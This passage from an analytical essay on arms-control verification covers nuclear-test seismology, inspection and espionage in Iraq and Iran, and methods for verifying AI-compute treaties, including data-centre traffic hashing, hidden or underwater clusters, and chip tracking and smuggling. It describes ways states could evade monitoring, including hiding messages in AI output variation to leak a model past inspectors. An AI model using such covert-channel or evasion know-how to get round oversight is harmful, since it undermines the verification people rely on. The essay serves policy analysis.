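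Daley adds that decoupling was a real possibility that opponents of a ban could use in their arguments. Opponents assumed that everything would go well for the cheat, while supporters stressed how hard cheating would be and what would happen if the cheat got caught. Scientists could narrow the range of plausible assumptions but could not determine how much risk was acceptable.

### How the threshold fell

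The dispute persuaded governments to pay for seismology. From 1959, the Pentagon's Vela Uniform programme increased American funding for the subject many times over. It equipped more than a hundred stations around the world with standard instruments, so that researchers could compare the stations' records directly.

Scientists from both blocs also began to work together. In 1976 the Group of Scientific Experts started to develop and test a shared monitoring system, twenty years before there was a complete test ban to verify. In 1988 American and Soviet teams measured explosions at each other's test sites to help settle an argument about the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which limited underground tests to 150 kilotons. Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?* describes how accusations of Soviet cheating had stalled the treaty in the Senate. Much of the suspicion arose because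 rock under the main Soviet site carried seismic waves better than rock in Nevada, so analysts who used the Nevada scale overestimated the size of Soviet tests.

The negotiators of the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) designed a network of 337 facilities, including 170 seismic stations. By February 2026, 307 of the facilities were certified and operating, according to the treaty's organisation, the CTBTO (2026). The network can identify explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, which is about 3 per cent of the Hiroshima bomb's yield and a tenth of the smallest explosion the Geneva experts had hoped to identify in 1958.

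The network had its first nuclear test to detect on 9 October 2006, when it was still far from complete. North Korea had reportedly told China to expect an explosion of about 4 kilotons, but the actual yield was probably less than one. More than 20 of the network's seismic stations recorded it, and two weeks later a station in northern Canada picked up traces of radioactive xenon that matched a leak from the site. The network has since detected all five of North Korea's later declared tests, according to a CTBTO statement of 6 February 2026. This record is good evidence that the network can detect ordinary small tests, but weaker evidence that it can detect concealed ones, because North Korea wanted the world to know about its tests.

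The 500-tonne threshold is also only a rough global figure. Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, points out that it varies from place to place and is too high to detect weapon-sized explosions in cavities. Seismologists can lower it by comparing a new signal with records of earlier events at the same place. Liang cites an estimate by two specialists at Lawrence Livermore, an American weapons laboratory, that such comparisons may reveal tests of a few tonnes or less at known test sites. A state could avoid this by testing somewhere new, but it would have to build the new site unnoticed.

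In October 2025 Robert Floyd, the head of the CTBTO, had claimed more boldly in an official statement that its network "can and will detect any nuclear weapon test explosion anywhere on the planet". After an American accusation four months later, he had to be more precise.

### Lop Nur, 22 June 2020

On 6 February 2026, Thomas DiNanno, the American official who had presented the plans for AI and biological weapons in Geneva, accused China of carrying out a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020. He said China had used decoupling to hide it and had prepared for tests with yields in the hundreds of tonnes. According to Liang, this was the first time the United States had directly accused China of breaking its obligations as a signatory of the CTBT.

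A colleague, Christopher Yeaw, gave details on 17 February. NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026) reports that a station in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event about 450 miles (720 kilometres) away, at China's Lop Nur test site. Yeaw saw "very little possibility" that it was anything but a single explosion. The event was much smaller than ten tests at Lop Nur between 1990 and 1996, which had magnitudes of 4.9 to 6.5, according to the Redwood Coast Tsunami Work Group (2026). Magnitude is a logarithmic scale, so even the weakest of those tests shook the ground about 140 times as strongly as this event.

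The American account is at least arithmetically possible. A standard formula for explosions in hard rock is

magnitude = 4.45 + 0.75 × log₁₀(yield in kilotons)

For a magnitude of 2.75, the formula gives a yield of about 5 tonnes. If a cavity in rock had muffled the explosion by a factor of 20 to 40, the true yield would have been roughly 100 to 200 tonnes. But the formula is based on much larger explosions, and the calculation assumes, without proving, that the event was a nuclear test.

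China's foreign ministry called the accusation "completely groundless" and said that Washington was inventing a pretext to resume its own testing. Donald Trump had announced in October 2025 that the United States would test "on an equal basis" with others. China's ambassador in Vienna, Li Song, cited the CTBTO in China's defence, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026). Floyd had said on 6 February that the network detected nothing with the characteristics of a nuclear test on the day of the alleged test. But the network could have missed a test far below its detection threshold, so this did not clear China.

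Floyd said in a second statement, on 17 February, that the network had recorded two very small events 12 seconds apart, and that the CTBTO could not determine their cause with confidence from its data alone. It placed them nearly 60 kilometres apart, which fits badly with a single explosion, though estimated locations for such faint signals can be far off. NORSAR, a Norwegian foundation that monitors nuclear tests, found that the ratio of compressional to shear waves was consistent with an explosion. But it had good data from only one station, and natural earthquakes can produce the same pattern, so it could neither confirm nor refute the accusation.

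The evidence made public so far is too weak to show that China tested a bomb. *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, found no sign of a test on the alleged date, though a well-concealed one might not have left any. *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (2026), from the Polish research institute PISM, reports that no other government had confirmed the American claim by 17 February.

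In such disputes, CTBT members can ask for inspectors to search a suspicious area on the ground, but only once the treaty is in force. It still needs nine more ratifications, including those of the United States and China. The two governments therefore can't use these inspections to settle their argument, though either could have brought the treaty closer to taking effect by ratifying it. The United States is meanwhile working on its own detectors. On 30 September 2026 it set off chemical explosives and released radioactive tracers in a tunnel in Nevada to learn how to recognise a decoupled test, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (2026).

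### What a small test is worth

The National Academies' 2012 report, as Liang summarises it, lists what a state could learn from tests of different sizes. Tests below 100 tonnes could help a state check that weapons are safe and develop simple low-yield fission bombs. With tests between 100 tonnes and a kiloton, it could work on better implosion designs, validate some untested designs and try out compact weapons.

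One reading of this list is that a state would gain very little from hidden tests. China had carried out 45 tests by 1996. The nuclear powers also learn a good deal from computer simulations and from experiments that stop short of a chain reaction, so a secret test would help them only by adding to what these teach. Properly testing a new thermonuclear weapon takes a much larger explosion, which the network would probably notice. A state new to nuclear weapons has more to learn from a small test but is less able to keep it small. North Korea's 2006 test produced at most a quarter of its reported target yield, and a government whose test errs as badly in the other direction will be detected.

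American intelligence agencies reportedly take a more worrying view. ExchangeMonitor's *US intelligence* (2026) relays a CNN report that they see the alleged test as part of an effort to transform China's arsenal into a peer of the American and Russian ones. Compact warheads would help, because a missile can carry more of them. Suspicion of even a militarily trivial test may also do political harm by giving other governments a reason to resume their own. Reagan's officials had a similar worry about minor Soviet violations.

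For a single test, the first reading is more convincing. A new warhead normally takes years to get from a test to deployment, while American policy has long been to keep the Nevada site able to resume testing within about three years. A long series of tests could matter much more, but each test would give seismologists another signal to compare with the last, and the muffling could fail each time. Nuclear testing is a favourable case for verification because a state generally learns more from a larger explosion, which also shakes the ground more, so the most valuable violations are the hardest to hide. This is not true of biological weapons, because a state can grow an arsenal from a few vials that give off no signal.

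## What inspections reveal to a rival

Inspectors who searched a country thoroughly enough to find a few vials of bacteria would also see its army bases, company laboratories and much else. The last premise of the pessimistic argument is that states will find such access too harmful to accept. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) are concerned with the harm from what inspectors learn. They consider an inspectorate's budget negligible compared with the cost of arming.

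### When no level of access will do

Coe and Vaynman begin with a puzzle. An arms race is so expensive that both sides should prefer an agreement that leaves them in the same relative position for less money. Fear of secret cheating doesn't fully explain why such agreements are rare, because an honest state could let its rival look. Their answer has five steps:

1. An agreement has to make cheating a bad bet, which sets a minimum chance of detection.
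2. If the rival's satellites and spies already provide that chance, the agreement needs no inspectors.
3. If they don't, the state has to open up. Inspectors will then learn other things too, such as where its air defences are or how little ammunition it has.
4. This knowledge makes an attack or an arms race more attractive to the rival, which cannot bind itself not to use it. That sets a maximum on safe access.
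5. If the minimum is higher than the maximum, there is no agreement, even though both sides would gain from one.

Suppose inspections need a 50 per cent chance of detecting cheating to deter it, but the host can safely allow only enough access for a 30 per cent chance. With that limited access, the host would cheat. Enough access for a 50 per cent chance would deter cheating, but it would also give the rival information it would exploit. The host could therefore be right to refuse that much access even if it had nothing forbidden to hide.

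In the model, a deal would always be possible, however tempting the violation, if inspections revealed only whether the host was complying. Even a rival too slow to respond to cheating would lose nothing by signing, because it would be just as slow without a treaty. The assumption that a treaty does not slow a rival's response is the most doubtful part of the theory, since a government that trusts a treaty may cut its own programmes and become slower. Coe and Vaynman do show in an online appendix that their main results hold when both sides can arm.

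How severe the trade-off is depends on the weapon and on what else the host keeps in the same places. Inspectors checking a ban on producing fissile material would visit a few large plants. To check a ban on turning that material into weapons, they might have to visit many military bases, where work on a bomb can pass for ordinary explosives testing.

### Security as a reason and as an excuse

Between the world wars, the naval powers limited large warships without inspections, because battleships took years to build and spies could watch the shipyards. Limits on armies and aircraft would have needed inspectors, and Britain refused to admit them. The Admiralty warned in 1932 that some stocks of war material were dangerously low, which was acceptable only while other countries did not know. Ministers feared that France would stop trusting Britain's promise to defend it if inspectors revealed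 how little Britain had.

The 1980s talks on intermediate-range missiles suggest that the risk of admitting inspectors can fall. The United States first proposed inspections at any time and almost anywhere. The Soviets refused, and American officials eventually realised that they could not accept such visits at home either. Both sides later settled for intrusive inspections at fewer places. By then, Soviet leaders had concluded that their generals were resisting inspection mainly to hide waste and incompetence.

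The main objection to the theory, which the generals' motives illustrate, is that states often cite security when they refuse access for other reasons. Some want to protect trade secrets, as in the biological protocol talks, and others withhold access to gain leverage in negotiations. Coe and Vaynman judge the severity of the trade-off largely from what officials said, and officials who dislike a treaty have an incentive to cite the risk of spying. They add that the rivalries they studied account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries, but this does not show how much of that spending the trade-off caused.

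Some of their cases also have more than one explanation. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites for the success of the SALT talks, while Vaynman and Volpe later gave more weight to the growing difference between missiles and space rockets. According to New Books Network, Vaynman's latest book, *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), argues that domestic uncertainty created by a new leader or social unrest can make agreements possible.

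### Antennas in the relay stations

In principle, a neutral inspectorate could limit what a rival learns by telling it only whether the host complies. UNSCOM, the United Nations commission in Iraq, was supposed to be neutral, but American intelligence agencies used it for their own purposes.

UNSCOM ran cameras at Iraqi factories and laboratories, eventually at more than 300 sites. At first inspectors drove out to collect the tapes, but from March 1996 radio relay stations sent the pictures to Baghdad. Gellman (1999) reported in *The Washington Post* that the American technicians who built the stations were intelligence operatives who hid antennas inside them to intercept microwave signals between Iraqi commanders and their troops. UNSCOM had not authorised the intercepts, which were valuable to American military planners but had little to do with forbidden weapons.

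Gellman's story relied on documents and unnamed officials. Rolf Ekeus, who led UNSCOM when the stations were installed, doubted it because Iraqi technicians were always taking the stations apart. A White House spokesman told reporters that everything the United States did was to support UNSCOM, according to CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?*.

The US government did confirm a separate operation, known to UNSCOM's leaders, that intercepted the radio messages Iraqi security services used to direct the hiding of weapons. In Lippman and Goshko (1999), *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied*, American officials described the intelligence they received from inspectors as a by-product of the search. Such intelligence could still endanger Saddam Hussein, because the office that hid his weapons also protected him, and the US government was trying to overthrow him. Coe and Vaynman cite reports that the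 CIA used inspection visits to coordinate with coup plotters.

The effect on Iraq's cooperation is hard to measure. The press revelations came too late to cause the breakdown. UNSCOM had already left in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes, and Iraq did not let it return. But Iraq had long complained of spying, and Coe and Vaynman find that almost all the visits it obstructed were to places connected with Saddam's security, such as his palaces. They see far less support for the familiar explanation that Saddam obstructed inspectors because he wanted Iran to think he might still be armed, citing research that found no evidence for it and plenty against it.

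Iraq had other reasons to hold back. Braut-Hegghammer's *Cheater's Dilemma* argues that Iraqi leaders doubted that full disclosure would end the sanctions and had trouble controlling their subordinates. Keiger (2006) compares UNSCOM with the Allied inspectors in Germany in the 1920s and blames both failures on disputes among the victors and on the inspectors' lack of independent intelligence. Without it, inspectors have to borrow equipment and experts from governments that may have other aims, which makes the trade-off worse.

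In March 1999 a UN panel advised UNSCOM to use UN employees wherever possible instead of experts on loan, as Springer reported in *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*. The Security Council followed this advice when it created UNMOVIC that December. But staffing rules alone would not have exposed the antennas. A host also has to worry about who builds the inspectors' equipment, because a relay station on a hilltop seems much less intrusive than a search of a palace.

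### Iran and the people who bombed it

Iran says inspections served the governments that attacked it. Israel began bombing in June 2025, the morning after the IAEA board found Iran in breach of its obligations. Soon afterwards, according to the Vietnamese newspaper Sài Gòn Giải Phóng, the deputy speaker of Iran's parliament said the country would bar the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, and its cameras because information about monitored sites had appeared in Israeli documents.

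The board's finding gave the attackers an argument, but inspectors cannot keep quiet about violations for fear of how others will use their findings. Iran has not publicly shown that leaked inspection data guided the bombs. The attackers hardly needed such data to find the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow, whose existence had been public for more than fifteen years.

Iran has more to fear from inspections now, because nobody outside the country knows where all of its highly enriched uranium is. Telling inspectors where it is would reveal the most tempting target in Iran. The agency's restricted reports to governments also leak quickly. The Associated Press and Bloomberg both saw the 13 November 2026 report on the day it circulated. The agency protects detailed inspection data more closely, but Iran would have to trust it to keep the uranium's location secret.

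Hindustan Times' *US offers reward up to $20 million for Iran's nuclear program information* reports that the American reward, advertised a week earlier, covers information about Iran's nuclear facilities, equipment, scientific staff and their movements. Tehran Times' *Araghchi urges UN, IAEA to condemn US reward offer* reports that Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, asked Grossi on 10 November to prevent anyone from disclosing or misusing safeguards information. Iran also suggested that the money might tempt inspectors to spy, The Business Times reports, and Grossi replied on 12 November that the agency would try to protect confidential information. The agency can protect only what it controls, so an Iranian guard could still claim the reward, and a satellite could follow the inspectors' cars to a storage site.

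Iran told the agency that talks on monitoring could not proceed while the American president was threatening to attack its nuclear sites, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran tells U.N. nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). Western governments regard this as stonewalling. A government would give the same answer whether it was hiding a secret plant or afraid of being bombed, so the refusal is weak evidence either way. Fear of air strikes cannot fully explain Iran's limits on monitoring. It cut the agency's access in February 2021 mainly to press for sanctions relief, though by then it also blamed Israel for sabotage at Natanz and the killing of a leading scientist.

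The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran handled the trade-off by accepting less transparency. Coe and Vaynman describe it as providing close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but not of military bases, where inspectors might have gathered targeting information. Critics called this a weakness, but Iran might have refused a deal that included close monitoring of its bases.

### Checking without seeing everything

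Other methods are meant to give inspectors the one fact they need and as little else as possible. The simplest is managed access, which has been used for missiles as well as chemical plants. Under the START treaties, the host could cover the warheads on a missile before inspectors counted them, so the inspectors learned the number of warheads but not their design. They didn't learn whether each cover hid a real warhead, but this hardly mattered for a limit on numbers, because a dummy counted toward the host's limit. If the host said an object was not a nuclear warhead, inspectors under New START could check it with a neutron detector. American and Russian teams used these procedures for years.

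Some instruments give only a yes-or-no answer. The intermediate-range missile treaty allowed the Soviet plant at Votkinsk to keep making a missile that resembled a banned one. The Americans installed a scanner to check which type was leaving the plant without revealing the permitted missile's technical details. The scanner worked, but it could not detect missiles hidden or made elsewhere, and American officials accepted that the Soviets could conceal some violations.

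Identifying a warhead without revealing secrets is hard, because measurements good enough to recognise one also reveal its design. Britain and Norway built a prototype that analysed radiation measurements inside a closed box and showed only a red or green light. But the host may fear that such a box stores the measurements, and the inspector may fear that the host has rigged the light.

In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a way to check a warhead without recording its secret design. Inspectors would send neutrons through the warhead into a set of detectors. If a genuine warhead lets 300 neutrons through to one detector, the host secretly loads that detector with a count of 700 beforehand, and loads the others on the same principle. A genuine warhead then brings every detector to 1,000, which reveals nothing about its design, while a fake that lets 350 through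 produces 1,050. To stop the host from adjusting the counts to suit a fake, the inspector chooses at random which set of detectors to use on the object being checked and which on a warhead already known to be real. The test proves only that the two match, so it requires that known warhead. Researchers have tried the method on metal cubes, but no treaty has used it.

The monitors that the IAEA attaches to pipes at enrichment plants also protect secrets, because inspectors don't need to see how the centrifuges work. But the monitors rely on pressure readings that generally come from the operator's own gauges, according to *Centrifuge Sentries* (Tyler, 2020). Researchers at Los Alamos therefore built a prototype that works out the pressure from how much the pipe swells. It can detect an increase in the pipe's circumference of about the length of ten iron atoms. In 2020 its pressure readings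 were accurate to about 5 per cent, and the researchers wanted 1 per cent. Another prototype heats the pipe and estimates the flow from how much the gas cools it. Together, such instruments could show what is passing through the pipes they are attached to, but not through other pipes.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes recording a cryptographic fingerprint, or hash, of all traffic into and out of an AI data centre. A hash is a short string computed from data, and any change to the data almost certainly changes it. A good hash function also makes it impractical to recover the data from the hash. Inspectors would receive only the hashes, and the operator would keep the traffic. An auditor could later pick a hash and demand the data it was computed from. A secure facility would check that the data matched the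 hash and rerun the computation, without showing the data to the inspectors.

If 500 batches carried smuggled results, an auditor who checked a random 1 per cent of all batches would have a 99 per cent chance of picking at least one of them. An optical splitter would also protect the operator by giving it a copy of everything sent to the inspectors. Iraq had no comparable way to see what UNSCOM's relay stations were collecting.

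Matching hashes would show that the traffic fits the declared work, but not that the work is permitted or that no secret computation stays inside the building. Information could also still leak out, because AI outputs can vary slightly between runs and an operator could hide messages in the variation. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a fully used data centre with 200,000 chips could leak about 40 million bits a second this way, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Making outputs exactly reproducible would prevent much of this leakage. The design also assumes that someone guards against other channels, such as hidden radio links. It still needs testing, though Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small engineering team for a few months.

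Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, call the trade-off between transparency and security the central political challenge for some AI agreements. They judge that nobody could verify rules on data-centre computing today, but that five years of serious effort could change this. Even then, they expect only limited verification for AI-enabled weapons. They also recommend keeping AI hardware away from sensitive sites where possible, so that inspectors see fewer other secrets.

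All these methods protect secrets at known sites but do not find unknown ones. A monitor on a pipe cannot detect a second plant in the next valley. To look for that plant, inspectors would have to visit undeclared sites, including military bases whose location may itself be the secret, and covers or hashes would do little to protect it. Cankaya and colleagues likewise leave undeclared AI clusters outside their design's scope.

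## Finding hidden computing power for AI

An undeclared AI data centre would be much harder to hide than an undeclared centrifuge plant because it would use far more power. Specialists often measure computing power, or compute, in H100-equivalents, named after an Nvidia chip for training and running AI systems. In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) estimate that 100,000 H100s would draw about 150 megawatts, which is 750 times as much as Habib's small centrifuge plant.

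Forbidden work on the most advanced AI therefore takes a lot of money, space and power, at least for now. But it uses the same chips as permitted work, so a government that spots a large data centre in a rival's territory learns only that the rival is doing something with AI. The government still has to find out what the rival is using the chips for and whether it has others elsewhere.

### Why training takes so much plant

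An AI model consists largely of billions of numbers, called weights. During training, chips process huge amounts of data and repeatedly adjust the weights. The chips divide the work but have to exchange their adjustments constantly, so operators normally pack them close together and join them with very fast connections. Teague and colleagues report that copper cables between racks work up to about 3 metres, and that the optical cables in the first layer of the network reach about 50 metres. One standard design for only 8,192 chips has 292 network switches. A cluster of 100,000 H100 chips uses about 150 megawatts, of which about 70 go to the chips and most of the rest to the servers around them and the network.

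These machines also need frequent maintenance. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, unexpected faults interrupted training 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. If faults rise in proportion to the number of chips, a cluster of 100,000 would have one about every half hour. Technicians have to reseat connectors, clean optical fibres and swap failed parts, so the site needs staff and a steady supply of spares.

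By 2025 the largest clusters had passed 100,000 chips, cost billions of dollars and used as much power as a medium-sized city, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). Between 2019 and 2025, the performance of the leading machines doubled about every nine months and their power use doubled every year, so the power needed for a fixed amount of computing halved about every three years. At that pace, the work that takes 150 megawatts today would take 15 megawatts in ten years, which is still 75 times what the centrifuges need. If efficiency instead improved 1.6-fold each year, that drop would take about five years.

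### Known data centres and unknown ones

Baker and colleagues split verification into checking what states declare and checking that they have left nothing out. A state could leave something out by doing undeclared work in a known data centre or by omitting a whole data centre from its list.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a method called compute accounting for known data centres. The operator keeps a register of what its chips have done, and inspectors check the entries. The operator must then show that too few chip-hours are unaccounted for to allow a forbidden training run.

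Inspectors have little room for error when checking a large data centre for a secret run. Meta's 54 days on 16,384 chips come to about 21 million chip-hours. A data centre with 100,000 H100s has about 130 million chip-hours in the same period, so a secret run of that size would use 16 per cent of its capacity. Spread evenly over a year, the run would use only 2.4 per cent, and inspectors would have to account for almost 98 per cent of the chip-hours to rule it out.

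Scher and Thiergart expect such checks to be difficult. Inspectors could rerun some of the declared work, but only on computers that both sides trust with their secrets, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". Inspectors probably could not tell training from other work by power readings alone if the operator tried to disguise it.

They see more promise in restricting the connections between chips. Groups of 128 chips might keep fast links among themselves but have only slow links to the outside. The slow links could carry text to customers but not the constant adjustments that a large training run requires. Inspectors would need access to the building but not to the operator's code, and existing equipment would need only minor changes. The restriction would make permitted and forbidden work physically different, much as hardened silos helped distinguish missiles from space rockets.

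### Looking for the building

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* gives some idea of how well outsiders could use public information to find data centres missing from the list. Its dataset covers more than 500 systems but probably captures only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's AI supercomputing capacity. Most of the systems it misses belong to companies that were not evading a treaty and simply saw no reason to publish details. Intelligence agencies have better sources than the researchers had, but they would be looking for data centres that people were trying to hide.

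Satellites can photograph the construction of a large data centre, including its cooling equipment and electrical substation. They are less useful if the operator moves into an existing building. Elon Musk's xAI did this openly in 2024, when it installed 100,000 H100s in a disused appliance factory in Memphis.

The Memphis site also illustrates how infrared images can show whether equipment is running. In 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, which objected to the site's pollution, flew a thermal camera over it and found heat coming from 33 of its 35 gas turbines. The mayor had said that only 15 were running. The images settled the dispute in an afternoon, but the group already knew where the site was. Baker and colleagues class satellite images and open sources as less robust supplements to their six main layers of checks.

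The site's 150-megawatt power draw is another clue. But some steelworks use about as much, and a government can withhold its grid's records from foreigners or power the site with its own generators. Analysts who don't know what to look for may also miss even a heavy user of electricity, as they missed the magnets Iraq used to enrich uranium.

A large cluster also needs many people to build and repair it. Baker and colleagues note that whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence work can help with every part of the problem, from false test results to hidden buildings, and that these methods need relatively little preparation. To help manage the automation of AI research, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, recommends that American intelligence agencies develop ways of monitoring AI compute without other countries' cooperation. These would serve the same purpose as the satellites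 that made the SALT agreements possible.

### Data centres under the sea

Sinking the cluster in the sea would hide it from cameras. Companies have tried this on a small scale, mainly to save on cooling. Microsoft kept 864 servers in a steel cylinder off Orkney from 2018 to 2020. Fewer than 1 per cent failed, about an eighth of the usual rate on land, but the company dropped the project in 2024. The Chinese firm Highlander now runs commercial data-centre modules underwater off Hainan.

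Teague and colleagues examined whether a state could train an advanced model on the seabed unnoticed. Microsoft's cylinder drew 240 kilowatts, so a cluster of 100,000 H100s would need more than 600 of them. The study assumes larger pods of 2 megawatts each, in which case the cluster would need 75 to 100, spread over 1.7 to 9 hectares of seabed.

Powering and cooling an underwater data center would be fairly easy, because undersea cables already carry much larger loads and seawater removes the heat. Repairs would be the main obstacle, because with current designs technicians cannot replace a failed part without raising the whole pod. A government could install a lot of spare equipment instead, but this would be expensive and the government would still lose time.

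Finding the finished cluster would be hard. The heat from the pods warms the water by roughly

temperature rise = heat output / (heat capacity of water × current speed × width × depth of mixing)

A 200-megawatt cluster would warm a strip of water 100 metres wide and 10 metres deep by about 0.3 °C in a current of 0.17 metres per second. Sea surface temperature naturally varies by that much, and coastal currents are usually faster, which would reduce the warming. In a calm lake, 150 megawatts might warm the surface by 0.7 to 2.4 °C, so a cheat would have to avoid sheltered water.

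The cluster's transformers would also hum at 100 or 120 hertz, depending on the local power supply, and an underwater microphone might pick this up from 5 to 20 kilometres away. Territorial waters extend 22 kilometres from the coast, so a foreign navy would probably have to place its microphones inside them. Ships, wind farms and pumping stations also hum at these frequencies, so confirming that the source was a data centre would require a sonar survey of the seabed, which an alert host would notice.

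Such a project is easiest to catch during construction. Only about 60 ships lay undersea cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of these can lay the power cables that a large cluster needs. Satellites can track these ships even when they switch off their transponders, and can also watch the few shipyards able to make the pressure hulls. A cable laid before the treaty took effect, or as part of an ordinary commercial project, might still attract no attention.

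Teague and colleagues conclude that a working underwater cluster could stay completely hidden, but that satellites would be more likely to detect it during construction or maintenance. They also consider the sea an unlikely choice because a government has easier options on land, such as a mine with its own power supply or an ordinary industrial building that receives ordinary deliveries. Once completed, both might be easier to detect than pods on the seabed, but they do not estimate the chances.

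### Following the chips instead

Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than rely on finding secret data centres. They give four reasons:

- Secret data centres may be difficult to detect.
- New training methods may let many scattered data centres work as one, so there may be no single large building to find.
- Chips are closer to what a treaty would limit, which is the computing and not the building around it.
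- The supply chain for chips is narrow enough to watch.

They would still monitor buildings, but they expect chips to be the more reliable target.

Chips are also easier to account for than microbes because they do not multiply. Making advanced chips requires some of the most complicated factories in the world. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), only a few companies, such as Nvidia and Huawei, can design AI chips, and only a few manufacturers, such as TSMC in Taiwan, Intel in the United States and SMIC in China, can produce them. A centrifuge programme that builds its own simple machines may lack such a chokepoint. Harack and colleagues argue that strictly governing even one part of AI's value chain can be useful.

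A tracking system could begin with inspectors visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to show whether anyone removes them. Governments could start this immediately if they allowed the visits. A more technical option is to estimate each chip's location from how quickly it answers signals from servers in known places. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within a thousandth of a second must be within 150 kilometres of the server. A slow reply proves much less, because the chip could be far away or its reply could have been delayed.

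The chip identifies itself with a secret key stored inside it. If its owner extracts the key, another device can respond in the chip's place while the chip is used elsewhere. Scher and Thiergart think chips probably need better protection against tampering before governments could rely on this method. Chips already in use would also need an extra processor beside them.

Both methods depend on the initial count of chips, because inspectors will not notice if a chip that was never listed disappears. With tracking, inspectors therefore look for missing sales records instead of a secret building. That is often easier, as it was for UNSCOM with Iraq's growth medium.

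### What smuggling shows

The best evidence on how well chip tracking works comes from American export controls, which have restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about a third of China's AI compute and 3 per cent of the world's.

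Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated the number of smuggled chips in two ways. One estimate starts outside China, with indictments and press investigations into chips that left the legal supply chain. These allegations cover nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI reduced the total to allow for false reports and chips that never arrived, then increased it to allow for undiscovered smuggling. Its central assumption was that about a quarter of the smuggling had been discovered, based partly on similar detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. The resulting median estimate is 530,000 H100-equivalents.

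The other estimate starts with the market inside China. Epoch AI multiplied the likely number of dealers by the likely number of chips each one sold, then added an allowance for buyers who did not use dealers, for a total of about 700,000 chips.

The total depends heavily on the assumed detection rate. If 200,000 of the chips in the known cases reached China, a detection rate of 80 per cent would imply a total of 250,000, while a rate of 10 per cent would imply 2 million. Epoch AI says there is not enough evidence to tell which is closer to the truth. Combining the two estimates narrows the range, but some chips may be counted in both.

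Two earlier estimates are fairly close to Epoch AI's, but this is weaker support than it seems because the three are not independent. The Center for a New American Security estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024. An analyst at ChinaTalk built on that figure to estimate a cumulative total of 452,000 H100-equivalents, and Epoch AI used parts of the same work in its market estimate.

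One of the largest cases resembles material accounting. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia's own checks of its sites listed only about 86,000. The missing 50,000 may have gone to China, though Epoch AI's model includes the possibility that none did. In another case, a broker said that a $120 million order was large enough to require a visit by Nvidia staff. They came to check that the buyer had installed the equipment properly. Like the inspectors at Tuwaitha before 1991, they were on site but were not there to look for hidden activity.

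Public records can reveal smaller deals. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit group that investigates illicit networks, found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026. It also identified 50 shipments diverted through Vietnam, India and Malaysia, worth about 13.4 million dollars in total. American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting goods worth 2.5 billion dollars to a front company, nearly 200 times the value of those shipments. Trade records help trace routes but can miss most of the volume.

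Smuggling on this scale is some evidence against chip tracking, but export controls are a weak test of what a treaty could do. They give American officials no right to search data centres in China. Chinese law does not forbid dealers to resell the chips, and buyers never had to declare where they put them. If a treaty required China to list every large stock of chips, any unlisted stock would be a violation, however its owner had obtained it.

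The smuggling record may make hidden chips look easier to find than they would be under a treaty. The smugglers were mostly traders who had to find customers, which is how reporters found them. A government hiding chips in violation of a treaty would not need to advertise. It would not need to smuggle either, because it could make or lawfully buy chips and leave some off its declaration.

### How much a government could hide

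The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has tried to estimate how much computing power would escape a treaty with proper chip tracking. Its *AI 2040* recommends that the United States and China jointly slow AI development and delay superintelligence until 2040. The two governments would take control of the supply of new chips, trace existing ones through customer records, and move them to data centres that each side could audit.

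The group estimates that if China began a competent effort to divert chips a year before the agreement, it could obtain 0.1 to 1.4 per cent of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. The group sees a one-in-five chance that the true figure lies outside this range. The estimate assumes that the American government carries out the recommended policies competently. Astral Codex Ten, a blog whose author wrote some of the scenario, rounds the result to 98.5 per cent of chips found and 1.5 per cent hidden.

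Even a small percentage can be a lot of chips, because the scenario has about 200 million H100-equivalents in the world at the start of 2029. The range is therefore 200,000 to 2.8 million. The secret project in one branch of the scenario has about 500,000, which would draw about 750 megawatts if they were all H100s. Newer chips would need less power, but even a quarter of that would exceed the 150 megawatts of the cluster that Teague and colleagues considered. The estimate covers only the chance of obtaining the chips unnoticed. The government would then have to house, power and repair them for years, during which satellite images or informants could reveal them.

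Epoch AI's figures suggest that the AI Futures Project's range may be optimistic. Epoch's central estimate is that smugglers had taken 3 per cent of the world's AI compute to China by the end of 2025, about twice the upper end of that range. The two numbers measure different things, since investigators know about many of the smuggled chips and might trace more with access to data centres. But any chips they failed to trace could add to the hidden stock. Astral Codex Ten calls finding existing chips "only slightly harder" than controlling new ones, which is difficult to reconcile with the 50,000 chips missing from Megaspeed's sites.

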